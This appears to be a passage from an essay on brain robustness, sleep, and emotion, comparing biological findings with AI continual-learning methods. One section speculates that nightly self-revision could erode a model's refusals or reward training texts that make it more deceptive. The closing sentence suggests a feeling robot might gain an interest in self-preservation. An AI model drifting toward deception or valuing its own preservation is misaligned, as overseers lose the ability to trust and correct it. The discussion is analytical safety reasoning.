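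The comparison between brains and chips is imperfect. Brains have areas that specialise in vision or movement, for instance, and researchers usually remove thousands of neurons at a time. Still, Frisch draws a similar lesson from patients, following the neurologist Kurt Goldstein, who treated brain-injured soldiers during the First World War. The lesson is that finding where damage causes a symptom doesn't show where the brain performs the lost function. Some of these patients couldn't produce a word when asked to name a picture but could say the same word in conversation or prayer, so they hadn't simply lost the word.

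### Why brains survive damage

Brains survive the loss of parts for several reasons, including redundancy. If many similar neurons carry the same signal, losing a few does little harm.

Another is degeneracy. *Degeneracy in hippocampal physiology and plasticity* (Rathour and Narayanan, 2019) takes the term from Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally, who noted that parts with different structures can do the same job in some circumstances and different jobs in others. For instance, a person can lift a cup with either hand, but most people can sign their name properly with only one.

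Because of degeneracy, removing brain areas one at a time can make each look unnecessary even when the animal needs at least one of them. In monkeys, the frontal eye field in the cortex and the superior colliculus in the midbrain each have a direct route to the circuits that move the eyes. *Methods matter* reports that when experimenters remove either area, the animal has trouble making rapid eye movements only for a while, but when they remove both, the trouble lasts.

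The same thing happens within single cells. Some neurons in the hippocampus respond most strongly to inputs at a certain frequency, a property called resonance. Rathour and Narayanan show that a model neuron with two suitable types of ion channel keeps resonating if it loses either type but not if it loses both.

They also warn that a part isn't shown to be necessary just because removing it causes a deficit. Other arrangements might have been able to do the same job, but a brain can't necessarily switch to one of them after the damage. An animal that has lacked a gene since conception may also cope better than one that suddenly loses the gene's product as an adult, because its brain developed without that product.

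Brains can also reorganise, with surviving tissue taking on new work, and this can begin very quickly. *Rapid and Bihemispheric Reorganization of Neuronal Activity in Premotor Cortex* reports that when experimenters silenced the motor cortex of monkeys, neurons in a neighbouring area changed their activity in both hemispheres as soon as the animals' grasping suffered. However, reorganisation doesn't always restore what was lost. In an experiment described in *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain*, animals learned to prefer a place where they received cocaine. Researchers then silenced the hippocampal neurons that had been active there, about 6 per cent of those in the region. Previously quiet neurons became active and supplied a new map of the place, but the animals no longer preferred the place.

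Animals can also recover a behaviour without their brain activity fully returning to normal. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in the HVC of adult finches. The birds' songs were badly disrupted for 30 to 90 days and then returned to nearly their original form, although some of the activity in the song circuit was still abnormal.

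### Twenty million versions of a stomach circuit

Differences between healthy animals also show degeneracy. The best-studied example is a circuit of about 30 neurons that controls the stomach of crabs and lobsters. One of its rhythms, the pyloric rhythm, helps to filter food. A pacemaker group of neurons fires first, then a neuron called LP, then a group called PY, and the sequence repeats about once a second.

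In the lobster simulations that Kim cites, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder asked in 2004 how precisely the settings of such a circuit had to be tuned. They simplified it to three model neurons joined by seven inhibitory connections. From a large collection of model neurons with different mixtures of ion channels, they chose five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, all of which behaved plausibly by themselves. They gave four of the connections five possible strengths and the other three six possible strengths. The number of different circuits was therefore

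(5 × 5 × 6) × (5⁴ × 6³) = 150 × 135,000 = 20,250,000.

They simulated every one. The four million that Kim mentions, about 20 per cent of the total, produced a rhythm with the three neurons firing in the right order. The team then applied a stricter test, based on 15 measurements of real lobsters, such as how long each burst of firing lasted. Of the 20 million versions, 452,516 passed, or about 2.2 per cent. Some of these had very different connection strengths from one another, and different mixtures of ion channels.

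The circuit can work with more than one tuning, but its tuning still matters. Nearly 98 per cent of the versions failed the stricter test, even though the researchers had built them all from plausible neurons. Averaging several tunings that work doesn't necessarily produce another that works. In 2002 Jorge Golowasch and colleagues found that a model neuron with the average settings of a group of similarly behaving neurons could behave quite differently from them.

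Real animals vary in much the same way. The strength of a given ion current in the same identified neuron can differ two- to fourfold between crabs with normal rhythms. This supports Kim's argument about drift. It also suggests that producing a working stomach rhythm probably wouldn't require copying one crab's exact settings.

The differences become visible under stress. When researchers warm the crab's circuit from about 7 to 23 degrees Celsius, the rhythm speeds up, but the neurons keep firing in the same order and with the same relative timing. At higher temperatures the rhythm breaks down differently in different animals. One circuit may slip in and out of rhythm while another falls silent. Circuits that seem interchangeable at normal temperatures may therefore behave differently in a heatwave. A population with varied circuits might be more likely to include some crabs that survive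 a heatwave, but selection need not have favoured the variation for that reason and may simply not have removed it.

Circuits that produce the same behavior can even be wired differently. The sea slugs *Melibe leonina* and *Dendronotus iris* both swim by bending their bodies from side to side, and both use versions of the same neurons to produce the rhythm. But they connect these neurons differently, and one type that helps to generate the rhythm in *Melibe* doesn't do so in *Dendronotus*. In 2017 Akira Sakurai and Paul Katz used the drug curare to block certain connections in *Dendronotus*, which disrupted its swimming rhythm. They then used computer-controlled electrodes to give its neurons artificial connections like those in *Melibe*, and the rhythm returned. The neurons of one species could thus produce the rhythm with the wiring of the other. This suggests that this kind of swimming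 doesn't require either version of the wiring, although each slug may need its own.

### Measuring degeneracy and redundancy

Biologists usually define the two terms in words, which makes it hard to say how much of either a system has. Sajid, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference*, propose a way to measure them. They treat a brain as a system that continually infers the causes of what it observes, including the results of its own actions. Let *s* stand for a possible cause, *P*(*s*) for the probability the system gave it before an observation, and *Q*(*s*) for the probability it gives it afterwards. Summing over all the possible causes,

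degeneracy = −Σ *Q*(*s*) ln *Q*(*s*)

redundancy = Σ *Q*(*s*) ln [*Q*(*s*) / *P*(*s*)].

Degeneracy in this sense is how undecided the system remains between causes that could have produced the same outcome. Redundancy is how far it had to change its beliefs to explain the outcome. The two are linked by a third quantity, cost, which measures how unlikely the inferred causes had seemed beforehand:

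redundancy = cost − degeneracy, where cost = −Σ *Q*(*s*) ln *P*(*s*).

Suppose a system has data showing that someone lifted a cup, but not which hand they used. It assigned each hand a probability of 0.5 before receiving the data and still does. Its degeneracy is ln 2, or about 0.69, and its redundancy is zero because the probabilities haven't changed. If new data then show that the person used the right hand, its degeneracy falls to zero and its redundancy rises to 0.69. If it had assigned the right hand a probability of 0.9 from the start, its redundancy would be only about 0.11.

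Sajid and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated speaker that hears one of four words and has to repeat it. They damaged the model's equivalent of connections between brain regions, connections within a region, or both. With either kind of damage alone, the speaker still repeated about 70 per cent or more of the words correctly. With both, it managed about 26 per cent. If the two losses had added up, it would have managed at least 40 per cent. Similarly, the monkeys' eye movements suffered little lasting harm from one lesion but a great deal from two.

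The formulas give degeneracy and redundancy exact values, but they don't quite capture what Edelman and Gally meant. In one version of the simulation, degeneracy rose from 1.34 in the healthy speaker to 4.30 after both kinds of damage, even as performance collapsed. The measure rises both when a system has several good ways to reach a result and when it is uncertain. Redundancy here is a penalty for changing beliefs, whereas a spare pump is redundant in the ordinary sense and may be well worth having.

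### When spare parts are worth having

A part of the brain isn't necessarily an evolutionary accident just because the brain can carry on without it. The part may be needed only rarely, like a spare tyre, which a driver can remove without noticing any difference for years.

Brains need some protection against damage, because they lose neurons to injury and disease and have to keep working while their molecules wear out and their synapses change. Selection should tend to remove neurons that use a lot of energy and bring no benefit, though by Kim's figures it is too weak in large animals to remove small amounts of waste. A part that a brain can lose may therefore be a backup, or it may just use too little energy for selection to remove it.

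Whitacre (2010) argues in *Degeneracy* that parts with partly overlapping jobs have an advantage over exact copies. In a team of three, for example, one worker can cook and clean, a second can clean and drive, and a third can drive and do the accounts. If the accounts need more work, the third can hand the driving to the second, who hands the cleaning to the first. The first worker's spare time then helps get the accounts done, even though that worker can't do accounts. With exact copies, a spare cook could help only with cooking.

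Whitacre also describes simulations of evolving systems made of proteins. Systems with exact copies of proteins withstood mutations well but could evolve few new traits. When he replaced the copies with proteins whose functions partly overlapped, while keeping the total amount of each function the same, the systems still withstood mutations and could evolve many new traits. The model is abstract, so it doesn't show that brains evolved this way. Natural selection also can't preserve a part for future use, so the benefit to later evolution can't by itself explain why an animal has the overlap now.

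Spare capacity could easily have arisen by accident and become useful afterwards, like a protein's unused ability in constructive neutral evolution. That ability protects against damage and also starts a new dependence. Gould and Vrba would call spare capacity that arose this way an exaptation. So an animal's ability to live without a part doesn't show how the part arose, or whether the animal is better off with it.

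Artificial networks can lose many of their connections too. In 2015 Song Han and colleagues removed about 89 per cent of the weights from AlexNet, an image-recognition network, and retrained the rest without making it less accurate. But developers can't always just start with a small network. In 2019 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin found small networks inside larger ones that could learn as well as the whole, but only if they kept their starting weights from the large network. With new random weights they learned more slowly and less well, and the researchers had to train the large network to find them. Most of the large network's connections helped during training but were unnecessary for recognising images afterwards, just as the rats' motor cortex helped them learn a skill but was unnecessary once they had learned it.

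## Whether learning systems need sleep

AI models can run continuously, but most learn nothing lasting while they run. A system that kept learning might need sleep even if one that has stopped learning doesn't, much as a rat needs its motor cortex to learn a lever-pressing routine but not to repeat it. Whether a learning system would need sleep depends on what sleep does, which biologists still dispute.

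Biologists usually identify sleep by behaviour. A sleeping animal keeps still and ignores mild disturbances but wakes to strong ones, and after losing sleep it tends to sleep longer or more deeply. Nearly all animals studied so far meet these criteria, including jellyfish, which have neurons but no brain.

### The case that sleep is indispensable

For half a century, many sleep researchers have assumed that sleep does something no animal can live without. Nobody has found a species that never sleeps. A sleeping animal can't feed, mate or watch for predators, so sleep ought to bring a benefit that outweighs these disadvantages. Animals also die if experimenters keep them awake long enough.

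In *Sleep elasticity*, Gilestro (2026) accepts that losing sleep does harm but argues that none of these facts shows that a vital process can happen only during sleep.

Most of the deaths attributed to sleep loss come from experiments that were also extremely stressful. In the best known, Allan Rechtschaffen and colleagues kept rats awake on a disc above water. The rats ate ravenously but lost weight, couldn't keep their temperature stable, and finally had gut bacteria in their blood. Gilestro points out that prolonged high levels of stress hormones cause nearly the same symptoms in animals that have lost no sleep. Pigeons on the same kind of apparatus lost a lot of sleep but didn't lose weight or die. In a recent experiment, mice died within four days, but they spent that time standing in eight millimetres of water with wet fur. People also cite fatal familial insomnia, a human disease whose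 victims sleep less and less and then die. But the insomnia may be only a symptom, because this is a prion disease, in which misfolded proteins destroy brain tissue, and all prion diseases are fatal.

The argument from sleep's disadvantages assumes that they are always large. Gilestro replies that they vary and that animals sleep less when the disadvantages are greater. Pectoral sandpipers sleep 16 hours a day outside the breeding season. During three weeks of mating, some males stay active for up to 95 per cent of the time, and the males that sleep least father the most young. A male fruit fly housed with a female hardly sleeps and doesn't make up the lost sleep later. Captive sloths, which don't need to forage or avoid predators, sleep nearly 16 hours a day, while wild ones sleep fewer than ten.

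The daily body clock is even more widespread than sleep, yet many animals without a working clock live a normal lifespan in the laboratory. But when researchers destroyed the clocks of chipmunks living in the wild, predators killed more of them than of chipmunks with working clocks. A universal feature can therefore matter for survival even if no process inside the cells depends on it.

Daily sleep also varies about sevenfold among mammals, from under three hours in horses to about nineteen in opossums. This is hard to explain if they all sleep to meet the same bodily need. Gilestro suggests that sleep has up to three components. The accessory component, usually the largest, keeps an animal safely still when being awake would gain it nothing. The useful component consists of functions such as storing memories, which different lineages later moved into this quiet time, so they are exaptations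 in Gould and Vrba's sense. The vital component would be whatever an animal can't live without, if there is any such thing.

An animal could also keep still by resting awake, but Gilestro argues that such rest is too easily interrupted. In his model, interruptions end rests at random, so if rests last *m* minutes on average, the share that last at least *t* minutes is e^(−*t*/*m*). In recordings of fruit flies, quiet wakefulness lasted 2.2 minutes on average and deep sleep 27. The model predicts that about one period of quiet wakefulness in 9,000 lasts at least 20 minutes, compared with 48 per cent of deep sleeps. The recorded deep sleep was steadier than the model predicts, since no period of it lasted less than 12 minutes. An idle computer program stays idle until something starts it, so a computer does not have this problem.

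According to Gilestro, there is strong evidence that part of sleep lengthens or shortens with circumstances, but weak evidence that the accessory component evolved first. He says it is unresolved whether a vital core exists, and that nobody can yet measure how much of an animal's sleep belongs to each component.

Gilestro is less careful when he treats one animal that barely sleeps and lives a full life as proof that sleep is dispensable. An animal that never slept would prove it, but every known case still sleeps a little. He replies that people who think sleep is indispensable lower the amount they call vital whenever someone finds a shorter sleeper, and that they should say in advance how much an animal needs. That is a fair demand, but it doesn't show that animals can live without any sleep.

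### Flies kept awake for life

Some of the best evidence comes from an experiment in Gilestro's laboratory, reported in *Most sleep does not serve a vital function* (Geissmann, Beckwith and Gilestro, 2019). Cameras tracked fruit flies in separate tubes, and whenever a fly had kept still for 20 seconds, a motor spun its tube for one second. This was less stressful than constant shaking because it left active flies alone. The flies lost about 95 per cent of their sleep for the rest of their lives.

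The sleep-deprived males lived for a median of 41.5 days, compared with 46 for undisturbed males. The median for females was 37.5 days, compared with 41. The team reported a small effect in females and none in males, because the difference in males could have been due to chance. But the male median fell by slightly more than the female one, so the effect could be similar in both sexes. Most of the sleep-deprived flies lived for weeks on about a twentieth of their normal sleep. Of 881 undisturbed females, three slept for only 15, 14 and 4 minutes a day.

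The team acknowledged that the deprived flies could still doze for up to 20 seconds at a time. If a vital process needs only a few seconds of sleep at a stretch, the flies may have had enough. A fly in a tube also has food within reach and very little to learn. Its survival shows that most sleep isn't vital to its body under easy conditions, but gives almost no evidence about whether learning needs sleep.

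### Sleep as time for cell repair

Jellyfish and sea anemones may show what sleep did before brains evolved. Nature Asia's *Evolution* (2026) describes work by Raphaël Aguillon, Lior Appelbaum and colleagues on one species of each, both of which sleep for about a third of the day. The jellyfish sleeps mainly at night and the anemone mainly by day. In both, neurons had more DNA damage after wakefulness and sleep deprivation, and less after sleep. When the researchers increased the damage by other means, the animals slept more.

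The last result suggests that damage helps to control sleep and doesn't just build up during wakefulness. Philippe Mourrain, a sleep researcher who was not involved, told Scientific American that sleep gives cells a window for "key housekeeping tasks" (*Jellyfish and Sea Anemones Sleep Just Like Us*). But sleep could have evolved for another reason, and cells could have started using it for repair later. *Looking back*, a 2026 review of the origins of sleep, leaves open whether DNA breaks favoured the evolution of sleep or their repair is just a by-product of inactivity.

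Mexican cavefish don't fit the repair theory well. They sleep much less than their ancestors did. *Elevated DNA damage without signs of aging in the short-sleeping Mexican cavefish* reports that they have more DNA damage but don't seem to age faster. Perhaps they tolerate damage that would harm other fish.

If the main function of sleep is repair, brains need it because they are made of living cells. An AI itself needs no equivalent, because its weights are numbers that a technician can copy to another machine when a chip fails.

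### Sleep in one patch of an awake brain

Two other proposed functions concern learning. Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli argue that learning while awake strengthens synapses overall, until they use too much energy and have little room to strengthen further. Under their synaptic homeostasis hypothesis, sleep weakens them again. As an invented example, if no synapse can exceed a strength of 10 and two have reached 6 and 9, halving both gives 3 and 4.5. The second is still one and a half times as strong as the first, and both have more room to strengthen. The real process seems to be more selective, sparing some of the connections that matter for a memory.

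The other function is memory consolidation, which makes new memories last. In a widely held account, the hippocampus records events quickly, then reactivates those memories during sleep so that the cortex can learn from them slowly.

Both processes may depend on the slow waves of deep sleep. During these waves, neurons across the cortex fall silent together and then fire together again, with each change taking a few hundred milliseconds. Driessen, Squarcio and colleagues tested whether this pattern could serve the functions of sleep in awake mice (*Induction of cortical ON/OFF periods in awake mice fulfills sleep functions*, 2025; final version in *Nature Neuroscience*, 2026).

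The team kept mice awake for five hours by putting new objects in their cages. The mice carried genes that made their neurons respond to light, and for the last half-hour the team also sent pulses of light into a small area of cortex on one side of the brain. In ten mice the light activated inhibitory neurons, which silenced their neighbours, and in nine it silenced the excitatory neurons directly. The silenced neurons fired again between pulses. The mice stayed awake and active throughout.

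When the mice were allowed to sleep, the slow waves during the first hour were weaker in the treated area than in the matching area on the other side of the brain. Slow waves normally get stronger after a long time awake, so the treated area behaved as if it had already had some sleep. The difference disappeared within a few hours.

In six other mice, the team used light to silence neurons steadily. This reduced firing by about as much, but later slow waves didn't change. In all five mice that received both steady and on-and-off treatments, the on-and-off treatment reduced slow waves more. NIH's *Researchers trigger sleep’s restorative effect in parts of the awake brain* (2026) explains that some scientists had thought neurons simply needed a rest from firing. These results count against that idea.

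The on-and-off pulses also affected synapses. The researchers killed some of the mice before they could sleep and measured a receptor that makes excitatory synapses stronger. The treated side had less of it, and the reduction was about as large as after natural sleep.

To test memory, the researchers let mice explore a box with the same floor texture throughout. Nine mice then slept, thirteen were kept awake for an hour, and eight were kept awake for an hour while receiving the on-and-off pulses on both sides of the brain. A day later, half of the floor had a new texture. Mice tend to explore what they don't recognise, so more time on the new half suggests a better memory of the old one. The mice that received the pulses did as well as those that slept, while the mice kept awake without pulses did worse.

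This is strong evidence that a pattern of activity, rather than sleep itself, provides some of the benefit. The memory task didn't include steady silencing, however, so it's less certain that memory needs the alternation. The mice could presumably sleep for most of the day between the two sessions. If so, the pulses replaced an important hour of sleep rather than a whole night. *Making waves* (de Chassey, 2026) quotes outside researchers who say it is unclear whether the method would work in other parts of the cortex or reduce the whole brain's need for sleep.

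The mouse stayed responsive, but neurons in the treated patch of cortex fell silent briefly many times a minute, and the patch couldn't respond normally to the senses during those silences. Dolphins do something similar on a larger scale when they sleep with one half of the brain at a time. To get these benefits, a brain may need to take parts of itself out of use in turn, but it doesn't have to make the whole animal unresponsive.

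| Proposed function of sleep | What requires it | What an AI would need |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping still at unprofitable times | The body and its surroundings | Nothing, since it can be idle safely |
| Repairing DNA | Living cells | Nothing comparable |
| Weakening overgrown synapses | Learning, if connections have a limited range | Some control on the size of its weights |
| Consolidating memories | Learning, if new lessons disturb old ones | Some way to protect old knowledge |

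Controlling the size of weights is an easier problem than memory, and AI developers already do it without a sleep-like phase. A common method, weight decay, shrinks every weight slightly at each training step.

### Why networks forget

When a neural network learns a second task, it often loses almost all of its ability to do the first. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because both tasks use the same weights, and training on the second task adjusts them to fit that task even when this worsens performance on the first.

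A hypothetical network with two weights can show this. Its output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and both weights start at 0. Task A is to output 2 when both inputs are 1. Task B is to output 0 when only the first input is 1. Each training step removes the whole error by changing the weights of the active inputs by equal amounts.

1. Training on A raises both weights to 1, so the network answers A correctly.
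2. Training on B lowers *w*₁ to 0. The network now gets B right, but its answer to A has fallen from 2 to 1.
3. If the program trains on A again, the weights become 0.5 and 1.5. Another step on B makes them 0 and 1.5, and the answer to A is now 1.5.
4. After one more round the answer to A is 1.75, and each further round halves the remaining error.

The weights 0 and 2 solve both tasks, but training on B alone does not favor them. Mixing old examples in with the new ones, a method called replay, steers the program toward weights that solve both.

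Replay has a much larger effect in a real network. *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) used a standard test called split-MNIST, in which a network learns to recognise handwritten digits two at a time, then has to identify all ten. Without replay, the network scored 19.4 per cent, about what it would get if it remembered only the last two digits. The same kind of network scored 95.1 per cent when it saw all the digits in mixed order, so it had plenty of capacity but was forgetting earlier digits when they arrived in pairs. With a store of 1,000 old images to replay, the paper's main version reached 91.6 per cent on the paired task.

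### AI methods called sleep

Language models have a related problem. They can use the text in their current context, but they usually keep none of it when a session ends. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares such a model to a patient who can't form new memories. Developers can train the new material into the model's weights, but this risks overwriting older skills.

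Their remedy is a two-stage "sleep" during which the model receives little or no outside input. The first stage, consolidation, moves knowledge from a block of weights that changes often to one that changes less often.

1. The program calculates how recent material would change the faster block, but doesn't apply the change yet.
2. It adds a small set of new weights to the slower block and freezes the older ones.
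3. It trains the new weights until the changed model can imitate the model as it was before.
4. It applies the change to the faster block and clears the temporary weights that earlier sleeps had added there.

In the second stage, dreaming, the model writes practice texts about recent material. A randomly chosen extra part of the network helps write them, to mix in unrelated knowledge. The program then trains a separate copy of the model on each of the most promising texts. If a copy does better on a test, the program rewards the model for writing the text that copy was trained on.

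In one experiment, models answered questions about a passage they could no longer see. The original model got 31.9 per cent right, and ordinary training on the passage raised this only to 33.4 per cent. The full method reached 48.9 per cent, but only 35.7 per cent when dreaming was removed. SEAL, an earlier method in which a model also writes its own training material, scored 46.7 per cent, so most of the gain seems to come from training on material the model writes itself. Consolidation mattered more when models learned to translate two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A model that relied on its context alone lost most of what it had gained, while a model with three consolidation stages did nearly as well as if it had learned each language separately.

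The sleeping models also beat an earlier design that consolidates only while it is in use. But the sleeping models had an extra training procedure, so the comparison doesn't show that the pause in input caused the improvement.

A second method sleeps for a different reason. Lee, McLeish and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, studied models that periodically clear their stored context to save memory. Before clearing it, these models compress it into a matrix of temporary weights, *S*. Each new item changes *S* to

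α*S* + β**vk**ᵀ,

where **k** is a pattern that serves as a cue, **v** is the content attached to it, α fades older items, and β sets how strongly the new one registers. A single reading can store facts this way, but it leaves little time to work anything out from them. The researchers therefore let a model go over its context several times before clearing it.

The extra passes helped most on harder problems. On arithmetic problems with six operations, one model's accuracy rose from 41.9 per cent with one pass to 61.5 per cent with four. On problems with eight operations, it rose from 21.0 to 27.2 per cent. But training time grew roughly in proportion to the number of passes.

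The extra passes mattered partly because the researchers required the model to give each answer in a single quick pass, with no written reasoning, so any difficult computation had to happen beforehand. An offline phase is useful under that restriction, as it would be for an animal that has to react quickly when awake. A model with more time to answer could do some of that work while answering, if it still had the information.

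In *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (November 2026), Lee, Zhang and colleagues extended the idea to ordinary language models that don't clear their context. They trained models with up to 1.2 billion weights to pause after each stretch of text and refine their stored representation of it in one or more extra passes. On unfamiliar computer code, a model with one extra pass predicted the next fragment as well as a model without sleep, using 48 per cent as much preceding code. With three extra passes, it needed 42 per cent. One extra pass added less than 3 per cent to the time taken to produce text, and three added about 8 per cent. But the models with sleep did worse at first, before they had much context to refine.

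This improves learning from limited experience, where AI has lagged behind people. The passes refine the model's temporary store but don't change its lasting weights, so they don't solve the problem of forgetting.

### Consolidating without a night

The network that scored 91.6 per cent on split-MNIST replayed a few old images alongside each batch of new ones, with no offline phase. Zhang and colleagues allowed only about 10 per cent of the units in each hidden layer to be active for any one image. A connection contributes its weight multiplied by the activity of the unit that feeds it, so if that unit is inactive, the weight can change without affecting the current answer. The training program therefore stored old memories mainly in connections that the current images weren't using. It also switched off units that had just been active during the next batch, which freed more connections for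 replay.

With these rules, each replay step changed the network's answer on only about 0.3 per cent of the images it was processing. Resting the recently active units produced most of the accuracy gain. Restricting replay to silent connections added almost nothing to the final score, but it made the network's answers on current images more stable.

The team compared this with an "offline night", in which the network stopped taking new images and replayed old ones after each round of training. The nightly version scored between 88.5 and 89.0 per cent, or 76.9 per cent when the network saw the new images only once. Between nights, it also forgot older digits until the next replay session restored them. However, the advantage in the final score nearly disappeared on a second set of test images, where the two methods scored 91.8 and 91.5 per cent.

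Continuous consolidation took 16,885 replay updates and 8.8 minutes of training, compared with 480 updates and 1.4 minutes for the offline night. Adding a night to continuous consolidation raised the score by another 0.8 points, so the offline phase still helped a little.

The method did less well on split CIFAR-10, where the images are small photographs of ten kinds of object. It scored 28.4 per cent, compared with 31.6 and 30.7 for the two best methods. Those two also mix replay into ordinary training and have no offline night, so their higher scores are not evidence for sleep. Training with an offline night scored 25.1 per cent. With scores this low, none of the methods comes close to solving the problem.

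Continual learning therefore doesn't require sleep, or even an offline phase, at least for small networks learning to sort images. But a system with limited capacity that keeps learning new things does seem to need some way to consolidate what it has learned. A developer could instead store all the old data and retrain the model from scratch, which amounts to replay on a huge scale. This works but costs too much to do often.

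Whether a large model could learn for years without pausing is still unknown. Tests on digits and small photographs cover far less than such a model would encounter. Pausing to consolidate might also take far fewer resources than consolidating during use, in which case developers might give AI an offline phase for efficiency, even though the task doesn't require one. They could also run one copy of a model while another consolidates. No animal can do this, though dolphins come close by sleeping with one half of the brain at a time.

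### What offline revision could do to a model's values

A model that revises its own weights could change its values along with its knowledge. There is no direct evidence on how likely this is with the new sleep methods. Behrouz and colleagues measured accuracy on languages, facts and reasoning, but did not report whether a model became less honest, or more willing to help with dangerous requests, after many rounds of sleep.

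A model trained to refuse certain requests could plausibly forget to do so, because refusals, like any other skill, depend on weights that later learning can disturb. Replay would protect the refusals only if the replayed material included suitable examples. Dreaming adds a different risk, because its reward depends on whether a practice text improves a test score. A text that raised the score but also made the model slightly more deceptive would earn the full reward unless the test detected deception.

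Consolidation could instead preserve a model's values, including any bad ones it started with. Behrouz and colleagues' method should tend to do this, because it trains the revised model to imitate its earlier version and keeps most of the old weights frozen.

Small changes could matter if they kept going in the same direction. As an invented example, if a model refused 99 per cent of dangerous requests and each nightly revision lowered that rate by 0.1 percentage points, the rate would be about 62.5 per cent after a year. If each revision were equally likely to raise or lower the rate by the same amount, the typical shift over a year would be only about 0.1 × √365, or 1.9 points. Nobody has measured which case is closer to what happens in a model that sleeps.

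An offline phase would at least give developers a natural time to test the revised model before it returned to use, and to restore the previous version if its behaviour had become worse. With a model that consolidates continuously, they would have to save copies and test them on a schedule they set themselves, and the model would keep changing during the tests.

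## Whether capable minds need emotion

Emotion, like sleep, combines functions that may have different requirements. When a cyclist hears a lorry brake hard behind them, they drop their train of thought, their heart speeds up, and they feel afraid. The change of attention depends on a signal that ranks one matter above another and interrupts the less urgent one. The faster heartbeat is part of bodily emotion, which prepares muscles and organs for action. The fear is a conscious feeling. People usually have all three at once, but a smoke alarm interrupts whoever hears it without having a heartbeat or, presumably, any feelings. Even if minds need signals like the alarm's, it doesn't follow that they need a body or conscious feelings.

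### Interrupting a limited mind

In his classic paper *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, argued that a mind with certain limits would need something like emotion, and that programmers could supply it. He was answering the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had objected that computer programs, unlike people, pursued a single goal and had no emotions.

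1. A mind can work on only one or a few things at a time.
2. It has many needs, and the world changes while it is busy.
3. It therefore needs rules for leaving a task, for instance when the result is good enough, when time runs out, or when repeated attempts have failed.
4. It also needs something that keeps watch in the background and interrupts the current task when a more urgent need arises.

Simon identified emotion with the interruption in the last step. A loud noise can trigger it, and so can hunger or a worrying memory.

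The argument applies to any mind with limited capacity in a world that changes while it thinks. Driving a car requires interruption, but proving a theorem may not, since a program can finish the proof before it attends to anything else. The requirement is also modest, since computers in Simon's day could already suspend one program to handle a signal from a device, and nobody thought they had emotions. A data centre can even run one copy of a model to watch for problems while another works, though something still has to decide which problems justify stopping the work.

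### Choosing what to do next

In *Emotions as abstract evaluation criteria in biological and artificial intelligences* (2021), the physicist Claudius Gros starts from a different problem. He asks how a mind can choose between activities when nothing is urgent, which he calls the time allocation problem. He argues that no mind can solve it by calculating the lifelong consequences of every option, because the computing needed to forecast a complex world grows exponentially with the length of the forecast. A mind can work out where an option leads by reasoning, but it needs something else to assign a value to the result.

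Gros thinks emotions do this in people. They can apply to anything. For example, violin practice and a speeding ticket can both be frustrating. He concludes that AI at or above the human level would need emotions too, with finer distinctions between them as its options increased, though they might not feel like ours.

He illustrates the idea with a program that chooses which game to play. After each game, it classes the experience as satisfying, challenging or boring, using rules that apply to many different games. A game might count as boring, for example, if the program's estimated chance of winning never fell below 70 per cent. The program also has a "character", a preset mix of experiences to aim for. If *q*ₐ is the share of games that are of type *a*, and *E*ₐ is the mix of experiences that this type usually gives, then

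overall experience = Σ *q*ₐ*E*ₐ,

and the program adjusts the shares until this matches its character. Suppose, with invented figures, that Go is satisfying 40 per cent of the time, challenging 50 per cent and boring 10 per cent, while the figures for chess are 60, 10 and 30. A program whose character calls for 45, 40 and 15 should play Go three times out of four. If a run of weak opponents makes 40 per cent of its recent games boring, the excess of 25 points acts as a drive towards Go.

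So the function Gros describes takes only a little arithmetic. It is less clear whether an AI needs several such criteria, because a single score can also rank any set of options, and Gros didn't test his program against one that used a single score. Many AI systems don't have to choose their own tasks, because people tell them what to do. An AI that ran a company for a year would have to choose many of its tasks and would need some way of valuing them, but that method wouldn't have to resemble boredom or satisfaction.

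In an earlier paper, Gros (2010), in *Cognition and Emotion*, went further and argued that true emotion has to work in a particular way. Neuromodulators such as dopamine spread through a region of the brain and change how its neurons respond to their inputs. In his model, a neuron's output is

1 / (1 + e^(*θ* − *βr*)),

where *r* is its input, *θ* its threshold and *β* its gain, or how steeply it responds. With *r* = 1 and *β* = *θ* = 2, the output is 0.5. If a neuromodulator lowers the threshold to 0, the same input gives 0.88. Gros held that a system in which emotion was just another input could mimic only secondary features of emotion.

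But in this formula, raising *r* from 1 to 2 also gives 0.88, so an extra input can have exactly the same effect as the lower threshold. A change in gain instead multiplies all the inputs, but artificial networks can multiply signals too. The brain's materials therefore seem to require the spread of a chemical through tissue.

### Bodily markers and something at stake

The neurologist Antonio Damasio gives the body a larger role. In *Descartes' Error* (1994) he describes a patient he calls Elliot, who lost part of his frontal lobes when surgeons removed a brain tumour. Elliot still did well on tests of intelligence and memory, and he could suggest sensible solutions to social problems. But he couldn't organise his working day, lost his job, and put his savings into ventures that failed. Elliot described all this with almost no emotion.

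Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis. When a person considers an option, the brain partly revives the bodily state that followed similar choices in the past, and a bad gut feeling can lead the person to reject the option before reasoning about it in detail. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, links options to these states. Damasio allows that the brain can also simulate a bodily state without changing the body, through an "as if" loop.

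Another patient with similar damage shows that a lack of gut feelings can also help. He drove safely to Damasio's laboratory on an icy road because he didn't panic and brake where other drivers had skidded. But when Damasio offered him two dates for his next visit soon afterwards, he spent nearly half an hour listing reasons for and against each.

Kingson Man and Damasio extended the argument to machines in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). A present-day robot pursues its designers' goals, and success or failure makes no difference to the robot. Man and Damasio proposed building robots from soft, easily damaged materials full of sensors, and making them keep their internal variables within workable limits. Outcomes would then matter to such a robot, and it could judge an unfamiliar situation by the effect on its own condition, in a process akin to feeling.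 It might also acquire an interest in preserving itself.

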